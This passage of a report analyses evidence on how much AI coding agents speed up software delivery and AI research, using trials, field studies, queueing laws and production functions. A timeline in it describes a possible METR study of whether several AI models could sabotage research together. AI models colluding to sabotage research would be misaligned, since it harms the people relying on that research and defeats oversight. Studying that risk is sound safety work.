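The reported levels are harder to trust. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and both had overstated their gains.

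METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. This seems consistent with a large benefit, but the answers varied widely, and most of the benefit goes to employers. In a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and the framing of its questions.

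### Trials and field studies from the second half of 2026

Stronger evidence comes from studies that measure what people do. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that an earlier randomised trial of coding assistants, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, found an average gain of 26%, mostly among juniors. Newer studies cover agents and other kinds of office work.

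Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design*, tested Figma Make, a tool that turns written prompts into designs. They randomly gave it to half of a group of 50 designers and 50 product managers, and asked everyone to make the same three changes to a social media app. A moderator stopped the clock only when the result matched a reference image, so the times include failed attempts and repairs.

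People who finished the tasks took about 20% less time with the tool. Most of the gain came from product managers. Designers saved no significant time overall, and gained only on the hardest task, an animated comment panel. In terms of the delegation formula, this may be because designers can do simple edits quickly by hand, so *H* is small and there is little time to save.

The reference image specified most of the task, which a person would normally have to spend time doing. The 20% also covers only the people who finished, so the groups may not be comparable if the tool affected who finished. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool.

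*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. It estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without the tools, based on colleagues who used neither. The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over four months. As a check, the study applied the same method to a made-up start date in October 2025 and found no effect.

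The same engineers merged 15% more in weeks with three days of use, and 50% more in weeks with five or more, than in weeks when they didn't use the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't read this as cause and effect, since engineers may use agents most in weeks when the work suits agents. Engineers reported making changes they would never have taken on before, such as splitting a huge test project into five files, so part of the 24% is new work rather than time saved. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells these tools. Its engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the study measures the gain from adding agents to existing AI tools.

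He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.5 times the earlier level with continued use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The company put no limits on AI spending, and the researchers regard the result as an upper bound for the industry.

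To compare these results with METR's, the table converts the two increases in output into time per pull request, assuming the same working hours. For example, a 24% rise in output means 19% less time per pull request.

| Study | People | Change in time per task or pull request |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | +19% |
| METR, late 2025 | 10 returning developers | −18% |
| METR, late 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% |
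| Stewart and colleagues | 100 designers and managers | −20%, among those who finished |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers | −19% |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers | −11% at first use, −33% later |

Apart from METR's first trial, the savings range from 4% to 33%, far less than the transcript study's figures suggest. The two pull request studies include everything that agents don't speed up, such as meetings, so a smaller effect is to be expected. They also end in April 2026, before today's models came out, and the gains at He's company were still growing.

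These figures leave out the time other people spend reviewing. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than individual output.

In the delegation formula, reviewers who approve without reading lower *R* but also *c*, the share of faults they catch. He et al. found no rise in reverted changes or in fixes after merging. The automated reviewers, which covered more pull requests than humans did, may have caught enough of the faults, or some faults may take longer to show up.

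## From faster tasks to earlier finish dates

A developer who delegates the invoice feature saves up to 13 hours, but customers may get it only a day and a half sooner, because most of the lead time is waiting.

### Working time and waiting time

Lead time consists of working time, when a person or an agent is doing the task, and waiting time, when the task can't continue until something else happens. A software change waits for reviewers, approvals, test runs and other teams. A research project also waits for experiments to finish and for outsiders to reply.

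The invoice feature has a lead time of 64 hours, 48 of which are spent waiting. The table's breakdown of those 48 hours is invented but typical. In the agent column, 4.5 hours of attention and run time replace the 16 hours of building.

| Step | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until a developer is free | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Build the feature | 16 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Wait for a colleague's review | 16 hours | 16 hours |
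| Wait for the finance team's approval | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Wait for final tests and the next release | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Lead time | 64 hours | 52.5 hours |

If the agent succeeds, the developer's own hours fall by 81%, but the lead time falls by only 18%, which makes delivery 1.22 times as fast. METR's formula gives a model with a 27-hour horizon a 61% chance of success. At that rate, if the developer builds the feature by hand after a failure, the average lead time is 58.7 hours, which makes delivery 1.09 times as fast.

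Some organisations start measuring later. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the annual survey by a research group at Google Cloud, measures "lead time for changes" from when a developer commits code to when it runs in production. By that definition, the invoice feature has a lead time of 40 hours with or without the agent, because measurement starts after the feature is built.

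### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, about how much a computer gains from extra processors. If a share *f* of the original time can be made *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For the invoice feature, *f* is 16/64, or a quarter, and *s* is 16/4.5, or about 3.6, so the overall speed-up is about 1.22. Even if building took no time, the remaining 48 hours would limit the speed-up to 64/48, or about 1.33.

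| Share of lead time that is work | Work 3.6 times as fast | Work 10 times as fast | Instant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (invoice feature) | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.17 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.83 | 5.26 | 10 |

A much better agent hardly changes the speed-up in the first row of the table but nearly doubles it in the last. Someone who writes a program alone and uses it the same day is near the bottom of the table, while a large company's developers are more likely to be near the top. The same model can therefore help the solo programmer finish much sooner while barely changing when the company's developers deliver.

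### The critical path

Steps in a project often overlap, but Amdahl's law treats them as a single sequence. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and its length sets the finish date. Shortening a step outside that chain doesn't make the project finish earlier.

Suppose the finance team approves the invoice layout while the developer builds the feature. If the developer works by hand, the 12-hour approval fits within the 16 hours of building, so the lead time falls from 64 hours to 52. With an agent, building takes only 4.5 hours, but the approval still takes 12, so the lead time is 48 hours. Saving 11.5 hours of building therefore shortens the lead time by only 4 hours.

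Kwa, a researcher at METR, sketched a timeline of this kind for a study that METR might run with much stronger agents, on whether several AI models could sabotage research together. These are the steps on its critical path:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| A researcher develops ideas and writes a design | 2 |
| METR's leadership gives provisional approval | 2 |
| METR fine-tunes public models and waits for access to an unreleased one | 10 |
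| Agents run the tests on these models | 2 |
| A researcher reads the results | 2 |
| The researcher and an agent write the post | 2 |
| METR reviews it internally | 5 |
| The AI company reviews it | 14 |
| METR reviews it again | 3 |
| Total | 42 |

Agents take about eight hours in total to write the test software, analyse the results and revise the text, not counting the test runs. Review and approval take 24 of the 42 days. Fine-tuning and waiting for access each take ten days and happen at the same time, so speeding up only one of them would not change the finish date.

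Kwa estimated that writing the test software, which takes three hours in the timeline, would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. Adding 14 days to the current 42 gives a 56-day project, so agents that do this work in hours have made the project about 1.33 times as fast. Further improvement in coding could save a few more hours at most.

### Little's law and the review queue

These calculations hold the waiting time fixed, but faster coding can lengthen it, because developers who finish changes sooner and start new ones send more changes to reviewers.

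The operations researcher John Little published a formula for this in 1961. In a stable system:

average time in the system = average number of items in progress / average number finished per week

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in the newsletter of the software company CircleCI, describes a team that finishes 10 changes a week with 20 in progress, so each change takes two weeks on average. If AI lets the team keep 40 changes in progress but it still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks.

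A review queue gets long well before arrivals reach the reviewer's capacity. In the simplest model of a single reviewer, with changes arriving at random and taking varying times to check, the average time in review is 1 divided by capacity minus the arrival rate. The table gives these times for a reviewer who can handle 10 changes a week.

| Changes proposed per week | Average time in review | Average number in review |
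|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Increasing proposals by 19%, from 8 to 9.5, quadruples the time in review. Real teams wouldn't let this happen for long. Reviewers would work longer, skim, or ask developers to send less, and each of these has drawbacks.

If the wait for a colleague's review grew from 16 hours to 27.5, the invoice feature would finish no sooner than it would without the agent, even though each developer would still spend far less time building features than before.

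### How long agents' changes wait for review

On GitHub, pull requests from AI agents generally wait less time for a decision than those from people. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects decided on pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about ten times as fast as on human ones, and questioned how thorough the reviews were. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found shorter merge times for agents, perhaps because their changes are smaller and more focused.

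Median decision times can hide long delays. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports a median of under an hour for Codex but a mean of about 19 hours. For Copilot and Devin, the medians were 13 and 9 hours, and both means were more than 80. A typical change gets a quick answer, but a minority wait for days. A feature that depends on several changes is finished only when the slowest one is.

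Pull requests can also merge quickly because nobody reviewed them. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5% for human pull requests. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human work.

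If projects have gone back to reviewing agents' changes, they may have lost some of the early speed. But the evidence on review is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate depending on whether the person who started the agent counts as the work's reviewer or its author. They also found less discussion of agents' pull requests than of human ones, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found more comments on the pull requests of four of five agents.

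Open-source projects where people merge their own agents' work provide little evidence about companies that require a second person's approval. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, in which teams reported pressure on their reviews. That fits He and colleagues' finding that reviewer load doubled, but neither source measures how much longer a change now waits inside a company, which we would need to know for the invoice example.

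### Whether more software is released

The best evidence on what happens after code is written comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The paper combines public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. It matches each adopter with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had these tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

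| Output per developer | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage between typing code and publishing it. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at the later stages, such as reviewing. Agents also write wordier code, which inflates the first row but can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

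They ran the same analysis on two products without AI, to check whether people just adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Commits rose 109% for developers who started working alongside agents, compared with 23% for people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, and no long-run increase for GitHub Pro subscribers. The release figure is less certain, because releases are rarer than commits and the 1.3 includes nothing for agents that work alone, which can't publish releases. The effect on releases also built up gradually, as you would expect if code takes a while to ship.

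A developer can publish more by running more projects in parallel, each at the old pace, so a 30% rise in releases doesn't mean that each release arrives 30% sooner. The data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use, where approvals are likely to take longer.

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. People who used AI more reported higher delivery throughput than similar people who used it less. The group's 2024 survey found the opposite, with throughput 1.5% lower for every 25% increase in AI adoption. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

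These are self-reports from one point in time, and Google sells AI tools. The survey is also dated for this purpose because it mostly measures chat and autocomplete; 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode.

Companies that sell software to engineering teams report a similar gap between code written and code delivered. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat.

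CircleCI (2026), whose product runs automatic checks on code, compared activity on feature branches, where developers draft changes, with activity on the main branch, which holds the shared version. For the median team, activity rose 15% on feature branches and fell 7% on main. For the top tenth of teams, it rose almost 50% on feature branches and 1% on main.

By August, feature-branch activity had grown 40% since the first quarter and main-branch activity 17%, according to Confident Commit, which drew on more than 22 million runs of these checks. Checks on the median main branch ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter. Those on the most active 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier.

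CircleCI has a commercial interest in showing that checking code is the problem. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that CircleCI's figures count runs of an automated process, not deployments or features. A team that merges the same work in fewer, larger pieces would show less activity on the main branch without delivering less.

### Defects that send work back

Faster delivery doesn't help much if the change fails. The fix has to go through some of the same queues, and a broken main branch can hold up everyone else's work.

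DORA found that higher AI adoption was associated with more instability, meaning more deployments that needed urgent repair or unplanned follow-up. The 2024 survey had also found this, estimating that instability was 7.2% higher for every 25% increase in adoption. DORA found no sign that shipping faster made failures matter less by letting teams fix them faster. Instability hurt product performance and worsened burnout as much among heavy AI users as among others.

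*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) followed open-source projects after they started using agents. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, commits rose 36%, warnings from automatic code checkers rose 18% and code complexity rose 35%. In projects that already used AI in their editors, commits rose only 3% but complexity rose 43%. Complex code takes longer to read and change, so the added complexity may slow work on new features months later.

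The damage varies with how teams set up their agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports less damage to quality in projects that keep written instructions for agents alongside their code. CircleCI's figures also show some recovery. Early in 2026, only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. In October, Confident Commit reported that success rates had recovered and that developers were repairing broken branches sooner.

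### Why waiting time can also shrink

The 48 hours of waiting come from how the company works, which it can change. Some of the waiting can shrink even without such changes. The invoice feature waits 8 hours for a free developer because developers are busy building other things. If agents let them get through their backlog twice as fast, this wait falls to 4 hours by Little's law, provided nobody fills the backlog with new requests. The gain then rises from 1.22 to 1.32.

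Agents can also build the feature overnight, which cuts the original 52.5 hours to 51. That saves little time on this feature but more on a job that takes an agent all night. One person can also start several agents at once, as OpenAI's researchers routinely do, and try three designs in the time it takes to try one.

The larger savings come from shortening the queues. Suppose an AI reviewer catches routine faults first, so the colleague's review arrives in 4 hours instead of 16. Suppose also that the finance team approves a standard layout once, which removes the wait for its approval, and that the company releases software daily, which cuts the wait for release from 12 hours to 4.

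| Lead time of the invoice feature | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old process | 64 hours | 52.5 hours |
| Shorter queues | 32 hours | 20.5 hours |

The shorter queues double the speed of delivery without any agent, and adding the agent makes it 3.1 times as fast as it was originally. The agent also helps more with shorter queues, making delivery 1.56 times as fast, compared with 1.22 times under the old process.

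A trial at Adidas, described in the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, fits this pattern. Teams that could release independently and got quick feedback saw gains of 20% to 30%, while teams tied to the company's central planning software, where feedback was slow, saw little or no gain. The gains include increases in commits and pull requests as well as in the pace of features, and the teams may have differed in other ways.

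In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer similarly advises making teams smaller and moving people to the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that code otherwise piles up waiting for manual security reviews. DORA expects most organisations to slow down at first, while people learn the tools, check more code and adapt their testing and approvals.

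People disagree about how much code review AI can take over. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and forum threads about code review. Some writers argue that AI reviewers, or agents checking their own work, can replace human review, while others fear that developers will stop understanding their own code. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a team's expertise and review process, rather than AI itself, determine whether the effect is good or bad. Their theory still needs testing, and it is based on online writing, where early adopters and vendors are overrepresented.

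Skipping a review lets through the errors it would have caught. In interviews with engineers at large companies, Baolin and Harvey (*Balancing AI tensions*) found that the time saved writing code often goes into checking it. Shortening review queues without losing quality therefore requires faster ways to check code.

### METR's exercise with imaginary 200-hour agents

In March 2026, METR ran an exercise to explore how these effects would combine in its own work. One manager and two researchers of its staff acted as if they had agents with a 200-hour time horizon while the rest of the world still had the technology of February 2026, when the best models had horizons of about 12 hours.

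The game lasted two hours and covered two simulated working days. Players used a shared spreadsheet to record hour by hour what they and their agents were doing. Kwa ran the game and decided whether the agents succeeded. Agents had a 50% chance of succeeding at a clean, checkable task that would take an expert 200 hours, and an 80% chance at one that would take 40 hours. Kwa used his judgement for vaguer tasks.

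Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the real models, or done one to two weeks of work in two days. The agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them. The players spent their time understanding results on tasks that were easy for the agents, and checking results on tasks near the limit of the agents' abilities. By the second day, one researcher was spending all his time understanding what his colleagues' agents had built.

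The players found it hard to make good use of agents overnight. An agent could do perhaps 200 hours of expert work by morning, but only on a suitable task, such as improving a program against a fixed metric, so researchers had to arrange their projects to have one ready each evening. Choosing between projects and keeping track of them also became harder, because researchers had little reason to pursue only their best idea when agents could try the best three.

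Kwa expects steps that used to overlap with the coding to move onto the critical path, as the finance team's approval does in the invoice example. These steps include running experiments, collecting data from people, and getting feedback from colleagues and outside advisers. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, quickly ran into two of them when he needed to start new test runs and get other people's comments.

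He suggested that agents could loosen both by guessing the answer in advance. They could predict what METR's leaders would say about a draft report and what a planned survey would find. The author would use these predictions to improve the draft and send it out only when a real reply would add something. Researchers could similarly start long experiments before knowing whether they need them. This takes waiting off the critical path, but it wastes some runs and depends on good guesses.

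### Kwa's power rule

Kwa derived a rough formula from the result for how speed-up grows with time horizon. The imaginary horizon was about 17 times the real one, and the low end of the estimates was a threefold speed-up. If speed-up grows as a power of the time horizon, the exponent is 0.39, because 17 to the power 0.39 is about 3. He guesses that the exponent is roughly 0.3 or 0.4.

With those exponents, a horizon ten times as long makes the work 2 to 2.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires a horizon about six to ten times as long. The exponent is sensitive to the players' impressions of the speed-up. Their highest estimate, a fivefold speed-up, would make it 0.57.

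Several weaknesses bias the estimate in the same direction. Kwa acknowledges that players may have been optimistic about how much they would get done, and he decided whether the tasks that were harder to check had succeeded. Two simulated days are also too short to include the longest waits, such as the AI company's review, which takes 14 days in the 42-day timeline.

METR's pilot study measured a 1.8-fold speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5. If the horizon rose from 12 hours to at most 27, METR's highest published figure, the rule predicts a speed-up of no more than 1.3 to 1.4 times. The comparison is loose because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. The pilot task was a single optimisation problem with a clear score and nobody else to wait for, the kind of task where you would expect the largest gain.

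The rule also conflicts with Amdahl's law if the waiting stays fixed. It makes the speedup a power of the time horizon, so the speedup grows without limit as the horizon does, but the invoice feature can never arrive more than 1.33 times as fast. The rule could hold for a while if people keep reorganising their work to take waiting off the critical path, as Cunningham suggested.

Much of the disagreement arises because the players estimated how much work they got done, while the 42-day timeline describes how long one study takes. By Little's law, METR could finish three times as many studies by keeping three times as many in progress, but each would still take about six weeks. Kwa expects researchers to work this way until switching between projects becomes too inefficient, and then to spend the extra effort on improving each one.

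## From task speed to output and research progress

Amdahl's law assumes that more of one step can never make up for less of another. That assumption fits a series of approvals better than it fits research, because a researcher with plenty of code can plan less and try more things. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of several kinds of work. Depending on the formula, coding that takes almost no time could double a researcher's output or multiply it by fifty.

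### Combining two kinds of work

Suppose a researcher splits the week between coding and everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and writing up. The simplest production function, called Cobb-Douglas, is:

output = C^β × N^(1 − β)

*C* is the quantity of code, *N* the quantity of other work, and β the share of time that went to coding before AI. METR used this function, with β = ½, in its example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. If AI multiplies the code by *M* and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of *M*^β. With β = ½, four times the code gives twice the output.

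This formula has no ceiling. Each further doubling of code adds another 41%, however little thinking goes with it. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function adds a number, σ, for how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Kwa compares the extremes to left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, and to butter and margarine. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers then divide their time as well as they can, their output rises by a factor of:

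U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table shows the gain for a researcher who used to spend half their time coding.

| Speed-up in coding | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 times | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 50 |
| Free | 2 | 4 | No limit | No limit |

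When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however fast coding becomes. The four columns are almost the same for a twofold speed-up, so forecasters can't tell which σ is right using data from the early years of AI coding. They could tell only once coding took almost no time.

### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each of the company's engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

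In July 2026 Kwa estimated what that much code would imply for research. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up only coding. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, each researcher's output is then multiplied by 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is a serial uplift, meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast, rather than having 2.83 times as many researchers.

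The answer depends only weakly on σ because Kwa starts from how much code people produced rather than how fast they produced it.

| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
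| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up. Producing 8 times the code would then require AI to make each coding hour enormously more productive, and the hours freed for other work would also raise researchers' overall output. If the two are good substitutes, researchers code nearly all week, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase in code.

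Kwa thinks it implausible that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time coding, so he puts σ at 0.5 or higher. At σ = 0, the amount of code could have at most doubled. The eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes, if people write code only when it is worth their time.

The 2.83 estimate is stable across values of σ partly by luck. The effect of σ cancels out when code output has risen by about e², or 7.4 times, which is close to the 8 used here. With 30 times as much code, the same method gives 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 7.0 at σ = 1.5. Kwa expects code output to keep growing, which would make the estimate more sensitive to σ.

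The share of time spent coding matters far more. At 30%, the researcher's output rises to 1.9 times its original level, and at 70% it rises to 4.3 times. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

### Verbose code and code nobody needed

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work if AI writes more of them for the same result. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes were 1.22 to 2.57 times as long with AI (95% interval). Kwa's central estimate is 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code.

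Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two in the rise in code per person at Anthropic. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and newer Claude models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the rise since then probably reflects more functionality.

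More functionality isn't always worth having, though. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. These are the "Cadillac tasks" described in the section on human hours. METR's staff seldom get more than a 25-fold speed-up on such jobs. Someone who spends an hour on a job that would take 25 hours by hand presumably values the result at an hour of ordinary work or more, so the code is worth at least 4% of what the time to do it by hand suggests.

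That reasoning, like the whole calculation, assumes that people choose their tasks sensibly. Kwa concedes that coding with AI can be more fun, which would lead people to do it past the point where it helps research. He expects this distortion to grow with the speed-up, whereas the discount for wordiness is closer to constant.

He also tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. This version gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 for the individual researcher, or 1.8 to 2.1 with the correction for wordiness. His own central estimate is about 2.5, and he considers an uplift below 2 unlikely.

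Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that a twofold uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very low value, the growth in real code is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". Rush was also more suspicious of who is counted in the average. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor, so a change in who writes code could move the average.

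They disagree more about the quality of the data than about the economics. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by comparing the length of AI-written and human-written code for the same job, and by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

### From researchers' output to the pace of research

AI research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa uses a formula that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

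research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 for each researcher makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.52. The table applies the formula to the alternatives discussed above, assuming in each case that researchers spend half their time coding.

| Assumption | Growth in useful code | Researcher's output | Research speed |
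|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's starting point | 8 times | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| Code 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.09 times | 1.50 times |
| Rush's discounts | 2.5 times | 1.58 times | 1.29 times |
| Starting point, with other work also 1.3 times as fast | 8 times | 3.22 times | 1.90 times |

Greenblatt's formula is also a Cobb-Douglas function, so it lets faster researchers make up for scarce computing power without limit. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power were 0.5, the uplift of 2.83 would raise research speed to only 1.55 times its baseline, and even infinitely fast researchers would raise it to only 2.2 times.

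The formula may explain why Anthropic's own estimate looked low. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa thinks the company was measuring the pace of research, whereas he measures a researcher's output.

Anthropic's staff survey is harder to reconcile. The median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output, which would make research about 2.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a gain that large would mean the company valued its AI as much as having its technical staff work four times as many hours without tiring. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely.

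Computing power also triples about every year, which by the same formula makes research 1.6 times as fast each year with no help from AI. Kwa warns that after two years of such growth, a company's research could run 5.1 times as fast even though AI had only just doubled its speed.

### Weak links

Kwa's formulas have only two or three inputs. Economists who study automation usually split work into many tasks and ask how much the tasks still done by people limit total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so any task can be a weak link. In their model, automation replaces slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines, one task after another.

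In their model, which they fitted to American economic history, growth speeds up, but the effect builds slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The gains from machines spread over more and more tasks, but the tasks that people still do limit how fast output grows.

Under the CES formula, the limit on output depends heavily on the share of work that people still have to do. This table gives that limit when the other work takes no time and people move to the remaining tasks.

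| Share of work that becomes free | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain arrives with the last tasks. The model would therefore predict gains that are too slow if AI took over the remaining work quickly instead of at the historical pace, as people with short AI timelines expect. The same would be true if firms found ways to do without the weak links, which would raise σ. The eightfold code figure is some evidence that σ isn't close to zero within an AI company, but it isn't evidence about a whole economy.

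### Tasks whose quality multiplies

*O-Ring Automation*, by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, starts from a different kind of dependence between tasks. It builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which the quality of a product is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product. The name refers to the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can put more care into the others.

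Suppose a job has four tasks and a worker does each at a quality of 0.8. The product of the four qualities is 0.8^4, or 0.41. An agent then takes over one task and does it at 0.7. If the freed time lets the worker raise the other three to 0.9, the product rises to 0.51, so handing over a task can help even if the agent does it worse than the worker. Handing over a second task at 0.7 might let the worker raise the last two to 0.95, but the product would fall to 0.44.

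These numbers are invented, but Gans and Goldfarb's results follow the same logic. Whether a firm automates one task depends on which others it has automated, so it may automate several at once rather than one at a time. Partial automation can raise workers' pay because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Many forecasts add up the tasks that AI could do in each occupation, and they therefore overstate how many workers AI displaces.

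The model fits a surgical operation or a rocket launch better than work where someone can find and fix a fault later. It would also mislead if extra time barely improved the remaining tasks, or if workers used the time to start more projects, as the developers in He and colleagues' study seem to have done.

### Chains of steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer and four co-authors, models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI do several neighbouring steps in a row and check only at the end.

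In a hypothetical workflow, three steps each take a person 2 hours, and each handoff from AI to a person requires a 1.5-hour check. The AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first and last steps but 70% of the time on the middle one. When it fails, a person redoes the work by hand.

| Who does the three steps | Expected human hours |
|---|---|
| A person does all three | 6 |
| AI does the outer steps, a person the middle one | 5.2 |
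| AI does all three, with one check at the end | 3.7 |

The middle step isn't worth delegating alone, since checking and redoing it would take an average of 2.1 hours, compared with 2 hours by hand. It becomes worth delegating because the steps next to it are. A firm that assigns each step to whoever does it best can therefore divide the work badly. Gains in the model also come in jumps, because a small improvement on one weak step can join two short chains of delegated steps into a long one.

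That is one reason benchmark hours might understate impact. A somewhat longer time horizon could let an agent get past the step where it used to hand the work back to a person. Demirer and his co-authors also found that people tend to hand adjacent steps to AI, and that they use AI less in jobs where the AI-friendly steps are scattered.

The time saved depends entirely on checking the finished chain only once. If that check took as long as three separate checks, the total would be 6.7 hours, longer than doing everything by hand. In the earlier delegation estimates, review time grew with task length, so the model probably overstates the time saved on long chains of work that a reviewer must read closely. It is more accurate when a single test can verify the result.

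### Counting money instead of hours

A time horizon doesn't account for cost, so an agent that succeeds after spending thousands of dollars on experiments counts the same as one that succeeds for a dollar. In July 2026 METR proposed an alternative measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

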